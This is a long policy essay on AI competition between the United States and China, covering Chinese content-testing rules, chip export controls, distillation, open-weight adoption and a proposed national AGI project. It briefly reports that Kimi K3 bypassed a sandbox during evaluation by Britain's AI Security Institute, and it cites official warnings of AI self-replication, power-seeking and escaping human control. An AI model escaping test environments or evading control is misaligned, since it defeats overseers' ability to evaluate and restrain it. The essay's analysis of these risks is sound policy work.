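| Testing the model's answers | Build a bank of 2,000 questions on 31 risks; check answers to 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
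| Questions the model should refuse | Build a bank of 500 and try 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Build a bank of 500 and try 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Eight of the 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, separatism and pornography, concern political and social order. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Each political or discrimination risk needs at least 50 questions, so these two groups account for at least 850 of the 2,000.

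The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing by training its model to refuse every political question. The questions that a model should answer include ones on China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

A company can predict fairly well whether its model will pass the test, but not how long officials will take. With a random sample of 1,000 questions, a model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time will pass about 99 times out of 100, while a model that does so 88% of the time will pass about three times.

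Approvals were slow at first. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for permission, and that others gave up generative AI and turned to industrial applications. Baidu waited six months to release ERNIE during this period. The CAC had registered only 64 services by December 2023, but the total rose to 188 by August 2024 and 302 by that December (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). Another 446 completed filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026).

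Approvals rose from about 16 a month in the first eight months of 2024 to 37 a month in 2025. The regulator could clearly handle more filings than before, but the totals do not show how long each company waited or how many gave up.

### Why China kept pace

Sheehan thinks capital, research talent and computing power matter much more than policy, and does not credit the rules with China's progress. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers to build at scale. American companies have far more capital and computing power, which Sheehan thinks helped them regain some of their advantage in the year to June 2026.

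Sheehan argues that the way Beijing regulates also limited the burden of regulation. Chinese officials call their approach "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules quickly, revise them often, and leave the details to technical standards that companies help to write. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and MiniMax all helped draft the 2025 standard. Regulators knew little about how algorithms worked when they began meeting companies in 2022. They learned much more through years of regular contact, and enforcement became faster and more reasonable.

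This account fits the growth in approvals. But companies that help to write a test may also make sure that they can pass it.

Anthropic offered a different explanation in a May 2026 report. According to Fudan University's summary, the company said Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap to a few months by exploiting loopholes in American export controls, renting computing power overseas and copying American models' abilities from their outputs. In April, however, Kyle Chan had told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the copying was serious but could improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognised genuine innovations in Chinese laboratories' published work. In 2022, as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese.

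The two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic's matters for American policy even if it accounts for only part of China's progress. A country that is behind can make up for a regulatory delay by copying the leader, but the same delay might set the leader back more because it has nobody to copy.

### How far the Chinese case supports the argument

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models were four to fourteen months behind American models from 2023 to 2025, so "largely caught up" is too strong if the measure is time. It is safer to conclude that China did not fall steadily further behind. This is still significant, because when China's generative AI rules took effect in mid-2023, the gap looked likely to widen and American developers had no comparable duties.

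Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the rules. If the rules slowed them by 10% from August 2023 to the end of 2025, they ended that period nearly three months further behind than they otherwise would have. The measured gap varied by ten months over these years, so a three-month loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

The rules also affect AI services offered to the public much more than research. The 2023 regulation exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so the process resembles a pre-release review that lets research continue. The main exception is the vetting of training data, which has to happen before training. China's experience is therefore poor evidence about the effects of requiring a licence to train a model or ordering companies to suspend development, either of which could stop research.

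Enforcement is also uncertain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. If companies skipped the most expensive requirements, their burden was lighter than the written standard would impose, and China is weaker evidence about the effects of heavy regulation.

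Most of the required tests are meant to control content and do little to make AI safer in the sense American legislators mean. The list of 31 risks does not mention hacking or weapons. A 90% pass mark makes sense when a bad answer embarrasses the company or the Party, but it would be useless for limiting help with biological weapons, because a model that gave working instructions one time in ten would be extremely dangerous.

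The standard does require companies to audit their code, look for hidden backdoors in their models, keep backups and separate training systems from public ones. These ordinary security duties may slightly lower the risks of theft and outage, but meeting them does not show whether a model will stay within the limits its operators set. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox, or sealed test environment, in which Britain's AI Security Institute was examining it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

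This weakens the comparison with American safety laws. Testing for dangerous abilities might take longer than checking answers about politics, so China's experience does not show that such testing would take little work. But China's rules also require a lot of work that no American bill proposes, such as screening all training data for forbidden opinions.

China had extensive binding rules and remained the closest challenger, so it is a counterexample to the claim that regulation must make a country lose the race. Regulation could still slow a country down, and even a small delay could matter to a country whose whole lead is three to eight months.

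### The European comparison

The usual contrast is with the European Union (EU), which adopted a single comprehensive law, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and sets different duties for each. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) describes this as a "regulation first" approach and reports that only 13% of EU businesses use AI, far fewer than in China or the United States. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, says that strict European regulation is bad for innovation and accuses the United States of paying too little attention to safety.

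The 13% figure is weak evidence against the AI Act. It measures how many businesses use AI, not whether European companies can build frontier models. The Act's duties also take effect in stages, so many have had little time to affect either AI use or the ability to build frontier models. Europe has other disadvantages too. Zhou notes that it relies heavily on American capital and buys 60% of its AI chips from Nvidia.

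Energy is also a problem outside the EU. In April 2026 OpenAI paused a large computing project in north-east England, where the AI Act does not apply. According to Zhou, industrial electricity cost about four times as much in Britain as in America, and connecting to the grid could take three to eight years. OpenAI said it would go ahead when energy costs and regulatory conditions were suitable. Regulation was one of its concerns, but expensive power would have been a problem under any rules.

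China and the EU both regulate AI heavily, yet China has several companies near the frontier and the EU has none at the same level. The amount of regulation cannot explain that difference. China's use of narrow, frequently revised rules rather than one comprehensive law, a distinction Sheehan draws, might explain some of it. Talent, capital or the price of electricity might too, and two cases are too few to separate these causes.

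### AI as a state security asset

Until 2026, China's AI rules mostly concerned the content AI services provided to the Chinese public. That year the government also tightened its control over who could buy Chinese AI companies, hire their staff or take their technology abroad. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. By late May, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, as Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports.

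In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) described talks between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open-weight, including some unreleased ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The report relied on anonymous sources, and it was unclear whether any of these measures would take effect.

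On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Chan Ho-Him (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict exports of models with certain world-leading abilities or at least 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

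The exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not cover technology that was already public, and exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft appeared, so the proposal had not by then stopped foreigners from obtaining it.

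State ownership gives Beijing another form of control. Besides the state shareholdings that the House committees described, a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had invested in a batch of projects by October, Caixin reported. This money gives the government influence over companies, but Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu still compete with one another. China has therefore increased state control over AI without creating a single national project.

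Export limits could lower the risk that rivals obtain a Chinese capability but could also reduce China's influence abroad. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that a model improves as more people use it, because developers receive more feedback and other companies build software around it. Restricting exports would give up these advantages and push customers towards competitors. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* adds that limits could undermine Beijing's promotion of open models as a development tool for poorer countries. Both articles respond to the July reports. The October draft would avoid much of this damage because it would not restrict online access.

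Travel and funding restrictions may do more harm than the content rules because they affect talent and capital, two of the advantages that Sheehan considers more important than policy. A researcher who needs permission to attend a foreign conference may prefer to work elsewhere, and a start-up with fewer permitted investors may raise less money. China's success under its content rules from 2023 to 2025 therefore does not guarantee equal success under the security measures of 2026.

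### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have also begun to describe AI itself as a possible threat to the state and to humanity. An AI safety framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 was the first to include an explicit scenario of this kind. According to The Straits Times, it did not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. A 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

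The strongest warning appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. In *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid increase in AI's abilities, AI could develop goals that differ from what people intend and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan called for international cooperation and blamed certain countries for repeatedly imposing export controls on AI. Beijing had proposed its own export controls on AI a month before the essay appeared.

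Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). The post also cautions that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy. Such statements are evidence that senior people in China take the danger seriously, which weakens the assumption that Beijing would never restrain its own companies, but they do not show that it would accept a delay for the sake of safety.

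Binding rules would be better evidence, and so far the government has taken only modest steps toward them. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should have the final decision over what an agent does. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments.

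A general AI law could go further than the current rules. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that China would speed up work on basic and comprehensive AI legislation, Caixin reports. Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems but gave no date for the law. These standards could apply to training and internal use, which the current rules mostly do not cover. If so, Chinese developers could face research delays that they have largely avoided so far. A comprehensive law would also move China closer to the European model and away from the narrow, quickly revised rules that Sheehan credits with keeping the burden manageable.

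## American chip controls and China's independent AI development

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Even opponents of domestic limits, such as Dodge and Hochberg, support these export controls. The main argument against the controls is that they may slow Chinese AI now but lead to a stronger and more independent Chinese chip industry later.

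### Which chips and machines the controls cover

American officials rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Since October 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training large models, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

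The most important equipment that China cannot buy is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells it, and the first Trump administration had already stopped sales to China. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese chip factories instead use older machines and print each fine layer in several passes, which ruins more chips and makes the rest more expensive.

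The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as having expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | New limits based on TPP, which end sales of slowed-down chips such as Nvidia's H800 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data |
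| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights and that officials never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing of Nvidia's H200 for China |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that rent many chips to Chinese companies; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already did so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media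 companies, so officials will have to check what customers run.

The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the American threshold for a frontier model. A Chinese company could still rent fewer chips at each of several unconnected sites, but it would struggle to train one large model that way.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Officials see a high risk of diversion in these countries. In early December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to legislators that diverted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China* (Dent, 2026).

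### The intended effect and the feared one

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* points out that the controls restrict chips in order to limit China's AI development. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and by 2030 a leading model might need millions. A country that cannot get that many has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer users.

Critics fear that the controls have two side effects. Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia become guaranteed customers for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and give it revenue and practical feedback. Developers who are short of chips also have more reason to find methods that need less computing power. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that cheap open-weight models running on Chinese chips could eventually put China at the centre of the world's AI industry.

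Sales figures support the first fear. Chan says Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41%, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Within one or two years, Chinese factories plan to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year (a wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips). In 2014 China had already set a goal of leading the chip industry by 2030, so it would have tried to replace foreign suppliers anyway. But Chan thinks the American measures turned this into an urgent national effort, which he compares to the Manhattan Project.

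The controls on chips give Huawei more customers by keeping Nvidia out, while the controls on chipmaking machines limit how many of them Huawei can supply. The limit on supply is the stronger effect, at least for now. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home.

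Software also holds Chinese chips back. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. They can train on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). Chan says that another chip in the series, the Ascend 950PR, is more compatible with Nvidia's programming tools than earlier Huawei chips, which makes it easier for Chinese developers to switch. It is easier to switch chips for answering users' questions than for training, which requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. But the delivery company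 Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

### How large the compute gap is

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. They identified four buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI chips and worked out how much power that equipment could support. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. The three buildings in operation probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

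That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye's 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

Chip output, a broader measure of the two countries than a comparison of two sites, shows a similar gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that the total computing power of Huawei's chips is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. If Huawei's output rose fivefold, in line with Chinese factories' plans, Nvidia's would still be about five times as large even if it did not grow.

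The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. If the gap starts at 25-fold, Nvidia's output would have to grow more than eightfold by then, so the Council and Epoch AI are probably counting differently. They agree that Huawei will not catch up soon. Epoch AI expects shortages of high-bandwidth memory to ease by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in performance per chip to widen. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply that year, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

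A lack of electricity does not explain China's shortfall in AI chips. American data centres of all kinds will have about 56 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026 and Chinese ones more than 24, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). China's capacity is therefore over 40% of America's when measured in power but far less when measured in AI chips, as one would expect if the controls were working.

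All these figures are rough. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot tell how Chinese companies use computing power, or how they get around the controls, unless sellers have to identify their customers. Comparisons in H100s use each chip's top speed, so if poor software keeps Chinese chips further below their top speed than American chips, the real gap is larger than 14-fold or 25-fold.

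### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

Selling China good American chips, but not the best ones, might weaken Huawei by taking away its customers. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes a version of this policy that the United States tried that year. After a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump had said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips, which a Taiwanese company makes, first had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them.

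The Council on Foreign Relations opposed loosening export controls on the H200. It calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than the country could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would have about as much computing power as 37 sites like Horinger.

Sales did not reach that scale, mainly because Beijing restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting approval. Those chips had roughly seven times Horinger's capacity. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

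This episode weakens the case for selling American chips to China, because if Beijing protects Huawei's market, American sales will not capture it, however loose the controls become. The episode also shows how much short-term capacity the Chinese government is willing to give up for independence. Analysts quoted in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expect the new Democratic-led Congress to tighten the controls while the White House tries to keep relations with Beijing steady.

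### Why the models are closer than the computing power

Ho and colleagues estimate that methods improve sixfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power would need about 18 months to match it. Yet the best Chinese models are only about three to eight months behind, so something other than chips is making up much of the difference.

A single training run uses only a small share of a large company's chips. If Horinger ran at 40% of its top speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 needed less than that. The chip shortage affects Chinese companies more in the many experiments before the final run and in serving users afterwards.

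Chinese developers have also learned to use less computation and memory. Many of their models are a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek reduced the computation needed for long documents by having the model compare each word with only a selection of earlier words. Moonshot stores one model's parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones. Chan says Chinese laboratories pursue such efficiency largely out of necessity, which supports the critics' second fear. But the laboratories publish many of these methods, so American companies can use them too and combine them with more chips.

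Rented chips filled another part of the gap. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, summarises reporting by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that these were vital to training Kimi K3. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Because the company had a legal way around export controls, Kimi K3 is poor evidence that the controls fail when enforced.

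The compute gap would still matter even if Chinese models caught up completely. The RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the United States could use its larger stock of chips to transform its economy even while the two countries' models were equally good. With 14 times as much computing power, a country can run about 14 times as many copies of the same model. The commentary also predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025, but Epoch AI estimated that China remained at least four months behind.

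### Distillation

Developers can get around the controls without access to restricted chips by copying a stronger model. In distillation, a developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves computing power because modern models learn to reason partly by trying many solutions to a problem and keeping the successful ones, and a developer that trains on another model's answers does not have to repeat that search.

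The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on the subject in April 2026, titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan thought distillation explained only part of China's progress, but told the committee that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had documented such campaigns and that American companies were sharing information to stop them. In November, the chairmen of that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee took a harsher view, attributing much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities taken from American models.

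An estimate from inside DeepSeek falls between these positions. In October, according to Parekh's summary, its researchers estimated the gap with American models at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if distillation became impossible. Distillation would then narrow the gap by three to six months, a large share of the lead, but China would still be less than a year behind without it. The estimate comes from internal discussions that reached the press second-hand, and the researchers had no way to test it.

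Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers say that the newest American models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text, which could later reveal that another model had trained on it. The rule on rented chips followed in November. The gap between American and Chinese models in 2027 may show whether these measures work, but if it widens, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

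Distillation also limits what chip controls can achieve. The further ahead American models get, the more there is to copy from them, so part of any American gain passes to competitors. A laboratory that depends on copied answers can follow closely, but it needs its own research and experiments to overtake the leader.

### Whether China is racing to build AGI

The value of slowing China down depends partly on its goals. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are aiming not for AGI but to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services. They give special priority to robots, where China can build on its strength in manufacturing. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and that China's armed forces and security agencies have long sought to use AI.

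The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, sees a direct race between the United States and China. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, names two Chinese programmes that openly aim to achieve AGI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence works on AGI's core technologies, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence wants to build safe and controllable AGI systems. The think tank judges China better organised than the United States to pursue AGI, and uses this to argue for several American programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

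Both sides cite the Chinese government's AI plan of 2017. The Special Competitive Studies Project sees the plan's aim of world leadership by 2030 as a sign of national ambition for AGI, while Chan reads the plan as a programme for spreading AI through the economy. American intelligence agencies used similarly broad terms in their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025. They judged that China had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, an aim that a country could pursue with or without AGI.

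The two institutes show that some Chinese state bodies want AGI, but not that the leadership has made it a priority. Chan's evidence is largely public plans and industrial policy, so it does not rule out a secret AGI programme, which a government would leave out of both.

How Beijing uses its scarce chips would be better evidence. A government racing to AGI would probably concentrate them in one or two laboratories for very large training runs and stop those laboratories from publishing their best weights. A government that wanted wide adoption would spread the chips among companies and local governments and encourage open models. The chips waiting in Hong Kong fit the second strategy better. Leaders who expected AGI within a year or two, and thought the first state to reach it would win, would have had a strong reason to let all 600,000 in. Refusing them makes more sense for a government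 that expects a long contest, though such a contest could still end in AGI.

Beijing's intentions could also change in response to American policy. If the United States treats every Chinese data centre as part of a race to AGI and tries to cut off its chips, Chinese leaders may conclude that they need AGI before America has it. This risk of provocation is greater if Chan is right that China has not entered such a race, because the controls could then help start one.

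### American dependence on Chinese models

While Washington restricted the flow of chips to China, Chinese models spread in the United States. Chan says that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. According to Parekh, they also led global use in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. OpenRouter's rankings count tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from the company that made the model, so they understate the use of American models. They also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own computers, as many users of Chinese models do. The rankings are good evidence that cost-conscious developers like Chinese models, but they do not measure market share.

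The export controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, since a company with too few chips to serve the whole world can let customers supply the computing power. The House chairmen's report of 20 November 2026 emphasises a different motive, describing open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy, with state support, to make other countries dependent.

Investigators for the US lawmakers asked American companies which AI models they used. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls daily. DoorDash, a delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer,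 so spending figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread.

The chairmen compare this with the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. The new report warns that removing Chinese models could also take years (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

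The comparison exaggerates the danger of Beijing cutting off support, because network equipment needs continuing support from its maker, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without it. The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. A model is also easier to replace. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one built into a larger system, which is a serious disruption but a much smaller job than rebuilding a telephone network.

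Two other risks remain. A Chinese model may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect, such as writing insecure code in rare circumstances. Beijing could also stop the publication of new models. American companies would keep their old copies, but these would fall further behind every month, and companies that had built products around them would have to switch under pressure.

In August, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-backed newspaper *Global Times*, had quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the House report also names cost as a main reason for adopting Chinese models and finds that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.

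The chairmen's first recommendation is to develop such a model. Chan had proposed in April that the government offer American laboratories financial incentives to release open models alongside their closed ones. That would reduce dependence on China without forcing companies to give up cheap models before they have a replacement. But Chinese developers could also download the American models, study their design and distil them without using fraudulent accounts.

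## The proposal for a single American AGI project

Export controls protect the American lead by slowing China down. A more drastic proposal would lengthen the lead by pooling American companies' researchers and chips in one state-led project. That would also end the race between American companies, which can push them to skimp on safety.

### From an essay to a recommendation to Congress

The best-known version of the proposal comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects opinion in Washington to shift once AI can hack critical systems on its own or help novices make biological weapons, or once officials discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the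 leading laboratories.

Aschenbrenner presents the project mainly as a forecast, but also considers it the only sane choice. He doubts that a private company could withstand Chinese intelligence services determined to steal its model weights. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to be the most powerful military weapon at first, and does not want a chief executive or a non-profit board to command it. He also thinks that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period, while a single project with a clear lead could use part of that lead to work on safety.

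Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to establish a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the programme to have a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which requires suppliers to fill a programme's orders before other customers' orders.

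These measures are milder than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. Contracts and priority ratings could support several competing developers, and the commission did not ask them to merge. It also gave little evidence that China was racing to AGI. The key findings on AI in its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describe the United States as ahead in advanced chips, computing power and models, and do not mention AGI.

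### How the government could create one project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government could set up the project without buying the AI companies. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, the president could compel the companies to accept contracts for the project. The Act also gives the president power over the distribution of essential materials and facilities, so officials could send most AI chips to the project. Nobody else would then have enough computing power to train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges disagreement over whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

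Aschenbrenner expects a less openly coercive process, in which the companies agree to merge under heavy pressure. AI laboratories, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept strict vetting and constant monitoring. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, because most of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project.

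Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but proposes seven features that would make one safer. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones, and whenever "effective compute" had grown by a set multiple. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. Under their safety policies, OpenAI retests its models after a twofold increase, Anthropic after a fourfold one and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and the number of chips stays the same, a twofold threshold would trigger a report about every four and a half months, and a sixfold threshold would trigger one a year.

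Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to stop the project from training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. Separate teams would audit the project, estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage, follow rival countries' progress and develop ways to verify an international agreement. The project would also set limits on how far AI could take over its own research.

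The board's veto would be the most important of these safeguards and probably the hardest to use. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leadership to keep the option of giving up the race if nobody can make AGI safe, but Congress would have created the project to win that race. If tests looked worrying and intelligence reports placed China a few weeks behind, the board would have to justify a delay that conflicted with the project's purpose.

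### Whether pooling resources would lengthen the lead

A national project could be very large. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* considers one that takes the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme at its peak, about $244 billion a year. After three years at that level of spending, the project could carry out a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The run would use nearly 6,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's training did, and would happen about two years earlier than otherwise expected.

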